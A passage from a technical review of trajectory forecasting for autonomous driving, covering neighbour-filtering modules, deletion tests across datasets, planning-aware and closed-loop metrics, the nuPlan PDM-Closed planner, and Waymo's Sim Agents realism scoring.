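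The 28% rise for MTR has a different weakness, because deleting everyone else produces scenes that were rare in MTR's training data. Jost and colleagues also trained MTR and EDA on only a fifth of Waymo's data, and Roelofs and colleagues found that models with less training data are more sensitive to deletions. BeTop trained on the full dataset and still got 24% worse, so the small training set is probably not the main cause of MTR's rise.

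### Filters for neighbours

A filter that a vehicle can use must work without the true future. Jost and colleagues add a module, the *conditional information bottleneck*, between the part of the model that encodes the neighbours and the part that combines them with the map. It replaces the neighbours' information $X$ with a compressed summary $Z$, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -I(T_i; Z \mid H_i) + \beta\, I(X; Z \mid H_i)$$

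Here $I(\cdot\,;\cdot \mid H_i)$, the conditional mutual information, measures how much information one quantity gives about another once the agent's own history $H_i$ is known. The term with the minus sign rewards a summary that helps to predict the future $T_i$. The other term penalises the information the summary keeps about the neighbours, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The module needs no labels showing which agents matter.

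| Model | minADE without the filter | minADE with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.673 m | 0.664 m |
| EDA | 0.654 m | 0.640 m |
| QEANet | 1.053 m | 1.042 m |
| LAformer | 0.948 m | 0.985 m |
| BeTop | 0.988 m | 1.018 m |

MTR and EDA have lower errors here than in the earlier table because the Shapley calculation covered only scenes with at most 24 agents. The filter improved both by 1 to 2%, while LAformer and BeTop got worse by 3 to 4%. QEANet's gain is no larger than the spread between its training runs, and it appeared even when the model had no neighbours, so better use of neighbours cannot explain it.

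The filter did make forecasts steadier. With random noise on the input paths, the change in LAformer's error fell from 1.06% to 0.35%. EDA's sensitivity to deleting non-causal agents fell from 17.0% to 14.8% of its error, and its sensitivity to deleting causal agents fell from 72.7% to 65.6%. Jost and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it is at best ambiguous, because a model that ignored all other agents would get the best score.

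They acknowledge that the filter does not solve the underlying problem. Separately trained copies of MTR still differed in which agents helped them, and their use of non-causal agents still matched chance. The causal agents that helped all the copies did help more than before.

Other designs choose the neighbours more explicitly. IMPACT, the runner-up in Waymo's 2025 interaction challenge, passes only selected agents to its decoder. In an ablation on Waymo's single-agent task, Sun and colleagues found that selecting agents by how their paths wind around each other gave a soft mAP of 0.460, better than using all agents. Sorting relations into four classes raised the score to 0.473. *Curb Your Attention* (2024) estimates which agents influence which, then shifts the attention weights towards the estimated influencers. A network learns these estimates from recordings, so a link between two agents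 does not prove that one affected the other.

### Dataset, agent type and model

The deletion tests are easier to compare when they all use the same measure, the rise in average error after researchers delete every neighbour. In the BeTop test, researchers keep the other agent in the forecast pair.

| Data | Model | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Drone Dataset | Trajectron++ | 0% |
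| nuScenes | Trajectron++ | 0% |
| ETH/UCY | Trajectron++ | 3% |
| nuScenes | QEANet | 6% |
| nuScenes | LAformer | 8% |
| Waymo, interacting pairs | BeTop | 24% |
| Waymo | EDA | 25% |
| Waymo | MTR | 28% |
| SportVU basketball | Trajectron++ | 36% |
| SportVU basketball | Trajectron++ with separate edges | 57% |

The dataset makes the largest difference. The figure for Trajectron++ rises from almost nothing to 36% when only the training and test data change. Waymo's organisers searched for encounters between agents, while the ETH/UCY cameras recorded whoever walked past. The organisers checked their search with a version of Tolstaya and colleagues' interaction score, which exceeded 10 for 73% of pairs in the interactive set and 48% in the standard set. Training does little to teach a model to use information about neighbours if that information doesn't improve its predictions in most cases.

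The choice of model matters less, at least on nuScenes, where the rise ranges from 0 to 8%. Even this range may be partly due to differences between the tasks, because Makansi and colleagues averaged over several types of road user, and QEANet and LAformer use other scoring rules.

Agent type also explains part of the conflict. In Waymo's retraining test, adding the graph of agents to a network that also had the map and signals improved forecasts on the same standard scenes by 12% for vehicles, 6% for cyclists and 3% for pedestrians. Drivers must often wait for one another, while pedestrians can step aside. That fits the near-zero results on ETH/UCY and the Stanford data, but forecasts for basketball players, who are also on foot, depend heavily on the other players. Interaction probably matters more when an activity makes people's paths depend closely on one another, which is mostly not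 the case for people crossing a square.

The choice of test also explains some of the disagreement, though these studies do not show how much. On Waymo's standard scenes, a recurrent network given the map and signals had a 13% higher vehicle error when trained without the graph. Deleting the neighbours from MTR's input at test time worsened its results by 28%. The drop may be larger because MTR had little training on empty roads, or because its stronger encoder had learned more from neighbours. Retraining MTR without neighbours would separate the two explanations, but Jost and colleagues did not do this.

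## Whether better forecasts lead to better driving

A forecasting model can score better on a benchmark, and even make good use of information about neighbouring agents, without changing how the ego vehicle drives. To test whether lower forecast error improves driving, researchers have to connect the forecaster to a planner that controls the vehicle.

### The same error in two places

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving along a street at 10 metres per second, with car A 20 metres behind it and car B waiting in a side road ahead. The forecast puts A 2 metres too far back, which makes no difference to the plan. The forecast also has B stopping with its bumper 1 metre short of the ego vehicle's lane, but B rolls forward until its bumper is 1 metre inside the lane. The error for B is also 2 metres, but an ego vehicle that plans around the forecast may hit B.

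The direction of the error matters too. If the forecast has B rolling out and B stays where it is, the error is again 2 metres, but the only result is needless braking. ADE and FDE score all three errors the same. Best-of-$K$ scoring can miss the dangerous error completely. If one of six candidates correctly has B rolling out, the minFDE is zero, even if the model gave that candidate a probability of 1% and the planner ignored it.

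### Scores that take the plan into account

A *planning-aware* metric weights a forecast error by its effect on what the ego vehicle does. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, review several. *Planning KL divergence* (PKL), which its designers built to score object detectors, compares the plan that follows from the system's estimates with the plan that follows from the truth. Applied to forecasts, it can be written as

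$$\mathrm{PKL} = \sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P(x_t \mid T)\,\|\,P(x_t \mid \hat T)\big]$$

where $x_t$ is the ego vehicle's planned position at step $t$, $T$ is what the other agents really do and $\hat T$ is the forecast. Suppose the planner chooses only between braking and continuing. Given B's true path, it brakes with probability 0.9, and given the wrong forecast, with probability 0.1. The divergence is 2.5 bits. For car A the plan is the same either way, so the divergence is zero.

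If B stays put and the forecast makes the ego vehicle brake unnecessarily, the two probabilities swap and the divergence is again 2.5 bits. PKL therefore measures how much an error changes the plan, but not how much harm that change causes.

CAPO, a *control-aware* metric, keeps the ordinary distance error but gives more weight to agents that cause the ego vehicle to react more. Suppose the forecasts for agents A and B are each off by 2 metres, and A has a weight of 0.05 and B a weight of 0.95. Removing B's error cuts the weighted error from 2 metres to 0.1, while removing A's cuts it only to 1.9. An unweighted average would fall to 1 metre in both cases. CAPO takes its weights from attention, which is an uncertain guide to how much an agent matters. A third approach, task-informed prediction, assumes that the planner has a set of candidate paths and adds a training penalty for each of them.

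All these scores depend on the planner that supplies the plan or the weights, so a forecaster could rank first with one planner and third with another. Tran and colleagues also object that researchers calculate the scores on fixed recordings. In this *open-loop* evaluation, the recorded traffic stays the same whatever the system outputs. In *closed-loop* evaluation, a simulator carries out the planner's actions, and the next forecast starts from the resulting situation.

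### Constant velocity in a winning planner

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes the planner that won that year's nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. nuPlan is a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each test lasts 15 seconds, and the planner receives a detailed map and the exact positions of all other objects.

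Their planner, PDM-Closed, does forecast other agents, and it does so with the constant-velocity model. At each update it works as follows:

1. It makes a constant-velocity forecast for every agent over the next eight seconds.
2. It generates 15 possible paths for the ego vehicle, by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane.
3. It simulates the first four seconds of each path.
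4. It scores each path for progress, comfort and obeying traffic rules, including whether the ego vehicle would hit any of the forecast agents.
5. It drives the best path, or brakes hard if even that path would lead to a collision within two seconds.

The possible paths come from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following rule from 2000 that sets the acceleration from the speed $v$ and the gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead:

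$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left(1 - \Big(\frac{v}{v_0}\Big)^{\delta} - \Big(\frac{s^*}{s}\Big)^2\right)$$

Here $a$ is the maximum acceleration, $v_0$ the target speed, $s^*$ the safety margin and $\delta$ a constant. If the gap is twice the safety margin, the last term reduces the acceleration by a quarter of $a$.

nuPlan reports three scores from 0 to 100. The open-loop score measures how closely the planned path matches what the human driver did over eight seconds. The closed-loop scores measure driving: progress, comfort, speed limits and time to collision, with penalties that usually reduce a test's score to zero after an at-fault crash. In one closed-loop version the other vehicles replay their recorded paths, and in the other they follow IDM and so react to the ego vehicle.

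| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM alone | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PlanCNN, the best learned planner | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Urban Driver, learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PDM-Open, a small network | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

Removing the forecasts from PDM-Closed lowered its reactive score from 92 to 86. The simplest kind of forecast was enough to win, and it takes about 1 of the planner's 91 milliseconds. Dauner and colleagues did not report a version with a learned forecaster, so it is unclear whether better forecasts would have raised the score further, but only 8 points were left to gain.

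The short time scale helps explain why constant-velocity forecasts were enough. A car that brakes at 2 metres per second squared is 1 metre from its constant-velocity forecast after one second, 4 metres after two and 16 after four. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan, and the planner soon makes a new plan from updated positions. When a benchmark scores a single forecast six or eight seconds ahead, much of the score comes from errors that such a planner never acts on.

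The simulated traffic is also easy for a simple forecaster to predict. Dauner and colleagues warn that the reactive vehicles stay strictly in the middle of their lanes and are unrealistically passive, so none of them will suddenly cut in. PDM-Closed never changes lanes, so it avoids the manoeuvre where forecasting the other driver's response would matter most. This rule-based planner scored 12 points higher in reactive traffic than the human driver's own path, which scored only 80, in part because the controller drifts from the path it is given. The score therefore reflects more than how good the driving is.

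The winner combined a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, with a network. The challenge averaged the three scores, and with an open-loop score of 42, PDM-Closed alone would have averaged about 76 and lost to the runner-up, which averaged 87. Dauner and colleagues therefore added the network, which adjusts the planned path only more than two seconds ahead. The controller doesn't use that part of the path, so the hybrid drives exactly as PDM-Closed does. When they let the network adjust the first two seconds as well, the open-loop score rose to 87 but the reactive score fell to 58.

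This conflict between the scores concerns forecasts of the ego vehicle's own path. PDM-Open has the best open-loop score of any planner, although it receives only the lane centreline and the ego vehicle's motion, with no information about other agents. In simulation, its small errors build up until it leaves the road. Dauner and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use open-loop scores as the main measure of a planner. They did not test whether planners with more accurate forecasts of *other* agents drive better.

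### The same planner with eight forecasters

Tran and colleagues tested directly whether better forecasts lead to better driving by connecting each of several forecasters to two planners. The forecasters ranged from constant velocity to HiVT and LaneGCN, two networks that use the map and neighbouring agents. One planner, RVO, is simple. It picks a velocity to avoid collisions in the near future and ignores uncertainty. The other, DESPOT, searches many possible futures and allows for uncertainty and for how others may respond.

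The tests ran in SUMMIT, a simulator of dense urban traffic built on the open-source simulator CARLA. Each forecaster was tested in 50 scenarios per experiment, on 50-metre routes among randomly placed cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Tran and colleagues also recorded 59,944 scenarios in SUMMIT to train the forecasters and measure their *static* error, the kind benchmarks usually report. They could then compare it with *dynamic* error, which they measured while the simulated vehicle was using the forecasts to drive.

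The measure of driving performance is the average of safety, average speed and smoothness, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. Safety is based on the share of time steps in which the ego vehicle comes within 1 metre of another agent, because actual collisions were too rare with the DESPOT planner to be useful.

Static ADE had no significant correlation with driving quality. With DESPOT, the less accurate forecasters even tended to drive better, though not reliably so. Dynamic ADE had a much stronger correlation in the expected direction. Tran and colleagues then compared how much several changes to the error measure improved its correlation with driving:

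| Change to the error measure | RVO | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the error while driving | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| Count the best of several guesses | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Count only agents that may affect the plan | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Restrict the test to agents with complete tracks, or include incomplete ones | −0.22 | 0.16 |
| Whole gap to be closed | 1.00 | 1.65 |

They conclude that the *dynamics gap*, the difference between recorded traffic and traffic that responds to the ego vehicle, accounts for 77% of the mismatch with RVO and 70% with DESPOT. These percentages are not shares of a whole. The four changes add up to 1.42 for RVO and 1.97 for DESPOT, more than the total mismatch, so their effects must overlap. Counting only the relevant agents, the idea behind planning-aware metrics, helped with both planners but much less than measuring the error in the loop.

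The correlations are based on only eight forecasters. If the whole gap is the distance from a perfect correlation of −1, the dynamic ADE's correlation with driving quality is about −0.77 for RVO and −0.51 for DESPOT. With eight points, a correlation must be at least about 0.71 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the DESPOT result is not significant. Causation could also run the other way, since an ego vehicle that drives smoothly may make the traffic around it easier to forecast. In any case, measuring dynamic error requires a simulator, and anyone who has one can measure driving quality directly.

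### When a fast forecast beats an accurate one

The study's clearest result concerns computing time. In the test below, DESPOT had a fixed amount of time for each decision. The simulator ran in real time in the first case and slowed down in the others to give the planner 10 or 30 times as long to compute.

| Forecaster | Time per forecast | Driving score, real time | 10 times longer | 30 times longer |
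|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| Social LSTM | 14 ms | 0.649 | 0.715 | 0.733 |
| HiVT | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | 24 ms | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| Nearest neighbour | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |
| Nearest neighbour with surrounding agents | 248 ms | 0.530 | 0.633 | 0.677 |

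In real time, the planner drove best with constant-velocity forecasts. A planner that searches many possible futures needs many forecasts, so a slow forecaster leaves it time to examine only a few. When the planner had 30 times as long, HiVT's deficit against constant velocity shrank from 0.137 to 0.008, but only constant acceleration and the plain LSTM overtook constant velocity, while HiVT and LaneGCN never did.

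The forecasters that add information about neighbours have no clear advantage over their counterparts without it. Social LSTM was 0.005 ahead of the plain LSTM in real time and more than 0.03 behind when both had more time. The nearest-neighbour pair shows the same pattern with smaller gaps. The table doesn't report the spread between runs, and 50 scenarios per forecaster are too few to tell whether differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are real.

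The timings come from 2023 software on older graphics processors, and later networks can forecast a whole scene in tens of milliseconds. The trade-off remains for planners that request a new forecast for every option they consider. As in nuPlan, the planners received the exact position of every object, and a programmed motion model moved the other agents. Constant-velocity forecasts might do less well among people who hesitate and change their minds.

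### Traffic that reacts

Closed-loop results depend on how realistic the simulated traffic is. Rahmani and colleagues point out that popular simulators typically replay recordings or move other vehicles by simple rules. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the human did in the recording, a replayed car behind will drive into it. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) say in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that replayed traffic therefore looks far too aggressive, while vehicles that follow IDM are too accommodating. They set up a public challenge to build simulated road users that behave like real ones.

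The current rules of Waymo's *Sim Agents* give an entrant one second of history and a map. The model must produce 32 joint futures of eight seconds each, covering the ego vehicle and every car, cyclist and pedestrian in the scene, up to 128 agents. It must generate each future in 80 steps, advancing all agents by a tenth of a second and observing the new scene before the next step.

The rules also require the ego vehicle's next step to be independent of the other agents' next steps, given what has happened so far. This lets a developer replace the ego vehicle's software and keep the rest of the simulator. It also prevents other agents from reacting to a manoeuvre that the ego vehicle has not yet begun, the kind of leak that Tang and colleagues found in Trajectron++.

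### The realism score

Each scene has only one recorded future, so Waymo asks how likely that recording would be if the simulator were right. It uses ten features in three groups:

- **Motion:** speed, acceleration, and the rate at which the agent turns and how that rate changes.
- **Interaction:** collisions, distance to the nearest object, and time to collision.
- **Map:** leaving the road, distance to the road's edge, and driving through a red light.

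For each agent and feature, the scoring program sorts the values from the 32 futures into bins and finds the share $\hat P_d$ that falls in the same bin as the recorded value. It averages these shares over agents and time steps on a logarithmic scale, then takes a weighted mean over the features:

$$\text{realism} = \sum_{d} w_d \Big[\prod_{(i,t) \in V} \hat P_{d,i}\big(b_{d,i,t}\big)\Big]^{1/|V|}$$

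where $b_{d,i,t}$ is the bin that holds agent $i$'s recorded value of feature $d$ at step $t$, $w_d$ is the feature's weight, and $V$ is the set of valid agents and steps. If a car collides in 4 of the 32 futures and did not collide in the recording, its likelihood for that feature is about 28/32, or 0.875. In the 2023 version, collisions and leaving the road counted twice as much as the other features.

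A perfect copy of the recording scores less than 1 because the program pools the values from all time steps. It does this so that a simulated car can brake a second later than the real one without penalty. If a recorded car spends equal time in four speed bins, each bin holds a quarter of the values, and the copy's likelihood for speed is 0.25. The practical ceiling is 0.833, the score of Waymo's recorded futures under the 2025 rules.

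In the 2023 challenge, constant velocity scored 0.287, compared with 0.155 for random motion, 0.645 for the best entry and 0.722 for the recordings. Its 32 futures are identical, so it scores almost nothing whenever a car changes speed or turns. Adding random noise to the motion raised its score to 0.324, since varied futures score higher.

A model that forecasts well can still simulate poorly. Montali and colleagues ran the forecaster Wayformer in the same test. When it issued a new forecast every tenth of a second and repeated its most likely future 32 times, it scored 0.338, barely more than constant velocity with noise. When it followed each forecast for half a second before updating it, it scored 0.575. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) describe the general cause in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*. Small deviations accumulate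 until the model reaches situations that its training data do not contain, and frequent updates give it more chances to make errors.

Ordinary distance error ranked the entries differently from realism. The most realistic entry in 2023 had an average ADE of 3.86 metres over its 32 futures, compared with 2.50 metres for the Wayformer version that scored 0.575 on realism. Spreading the futures over several plausible outcomes improves realism but puts many of them far from what was actually recorded.

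### Where the best simulators stand

*Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists results under the 2025 scoring. The paper's own model, CNeVA, lets a user make individual agents more or less cautious.

| Model | Motion | Interaction | Map | Realism | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.225 | 0.433 | 0.454 | 0.3985 | 7.51 m |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.430 | 0.711 | 0.836 | 0.6988 | 1.88 m |
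| CNeVA | 0.473 | 0.748 | 0.809 | 0.7145 | 1.80 m |
| TrajTok | 0.489 | 0.812 | 0.921 | 0.7852 | 1.32 m |
| SMART-R1 | 0.494 | 0.811 | 0.919 | 0.7855 | 1.30 m |
| Recorded futures | 0.557 | 0.858 | 0.959 | 0.8330 | 0 m |

SMART-R1, which like MotionLM generates motion token by token, scores 89% of the way from constant velocity to the recordings. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), which introduced the model, reports a nearly identical score of 0.7858.

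Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, retrained a small model using the realism score itself as the reward, which raised its score by only 0.004, to 0.7867. They warn that the top scores may be levelling off because of flaws in the measure, not because simulated traffic is nearly perfect. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 score within about 0.002 of one another, so their order means little.

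Ahmadi and colleagues also tried other rewards. Rewarding a low distance error barely changed realism, which went from 0.7804 to 0.7801. They explain that once a simulated car has left the recorded path, a driver usually would not swerve back to it. A penalty for collisions and for leaving the road lowered realism slightly, to 0.7786.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) shows that a model can produce more realistic traffic and still drive less safely. The study trained agents mainly by *self-play*, in which copies of one driving policy learn by sharing the road with each other, and used a little human data to guide them. These agents scored 0.725 for realism. A version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755 but collided more often and completed fewer of its tasks.

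A simulator meant to test a planner should include some poor drivers. Montali and colleagues point out that distracted people exist, and that several entrants designed their models to remove collisions. A simulator that discards futures containing a crash may discard crashes that the ego vehicle caused and make the planner look safer than it is. The Waymo data also contain few crashes or near misses for a model to learn from.

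The Sim Agents score rates simulated traffic and does not rank planners. Newer simulators are starting to combine learned traffic with planner rankings. *WorldOcc* (2026) has both normal and deliberately adversarial learned traffic, and its planner leaderboard includes tests at different traffic intensities. Repeating the study by Tran and colleagues with this kind of traffic would better test whether constant velocity is enough.

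### Systems without a separate forecast

Some recent systems plan the ego vehicle's path directly from sensor data. *SimWAM* (2026), for example, uses images from a front camera. One of its two main networks starts from Wan2.2-5B, a video generation model, and a smaller network produces the path. The system was first trained to imitate human drivers. For two of its three benchmarks, it was then improved with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes instead of similarity to a recording.

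SimWAM does not output a list of agents with their future positions. A network that can generate video of traffic has to represent how vehicles and people move, so any prediction about a nearby cyclist is presumably somewhere in its internal features. An engineer cannot read that prediction directly, compute its minADE or check whether the system predicted that the cyclist would stop. Testing for interaction by deleting an agent would require editing that agent out of the images.

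Self-play can also remove the forecast, although it usually starts from tracked objects instead of camera images. Konstantinidis and colleagues describe a model that trained on more than 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, with no human data, and then achieved the best results on three driving benchmarks. Such a model maps the current scene to an action. It learns to give way because not doing so leads to crashes in training, and it never has to output a prediction of where the other car will be in three seconds.

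Dropping the forecast also removes a simple safety check. PDM-Closed, for example, brakes hard when its forecasts show a collision within two seconds. A developer could keep such a check by running a constant-velocity model alongside the network, since the model takes about a millisecond and its errors are small over two seconds.

The benchmarks for these systems don't show how well they anticipate others. SimWAM's developers used three:

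- **NAVSIM** scores a planned path in traffic that does not respond to it.
- **Waymo's end-to-end benchmark** covers rare situations and combines a score based on human ratings with the ADE.
- **PhysicalAI-AV** uses only the ADE and FDE.

The distance errors measure how far the ego vehicle's planned path is from the path the human driver took. Dauner and colleagues cite a study in which a small network that received only the ego vehicle's current motion was competitive on nuScenes by this kind of measure. The network had no information about other road users, so it could not have anticipated their movements.

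### Results on the road and in simulation

None of the planning experiments above took place on a public road. Except for the tests of camera-based systems, which used recordings, they also assumed that the vehicle knew where everything was. On the road, a forecaster has to handle objects that the vehicle's sensors detect late, lose or misplace.

Real driving cannot easily replace the simulations. The US rate is a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive roughly 270 million miles (440 million kilometres) without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. Ahmadi and colleagues cite an estimate of 2 million kilometres without a fatal crash, which is far too low. Comparing two forecasters by their effect on fatal crashes would take much more driving, and developers change their software long before then.

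Minor crashes and near misses are more common than serious crashes, so they could show sooner whether better forecasts lead to better driving, but researchers have concentrated on other kinds of test. In *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 400 publications on vehicles that share information with one another and with roadside equipment, and found that most evaluation still relies on simulation, selected benchmark data and offline tests. Sharing plans by radio would reduce the forecasting a vehicle has to do, but only for road users that carry the equipment.

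The most direct evidence on forecasting from the road is still Waymo's recall over the pickup truck that was being towed backwards. The faulty prediction involved an unusual object, and it would barely have changed an average error taken over thousands of ordinary cars.
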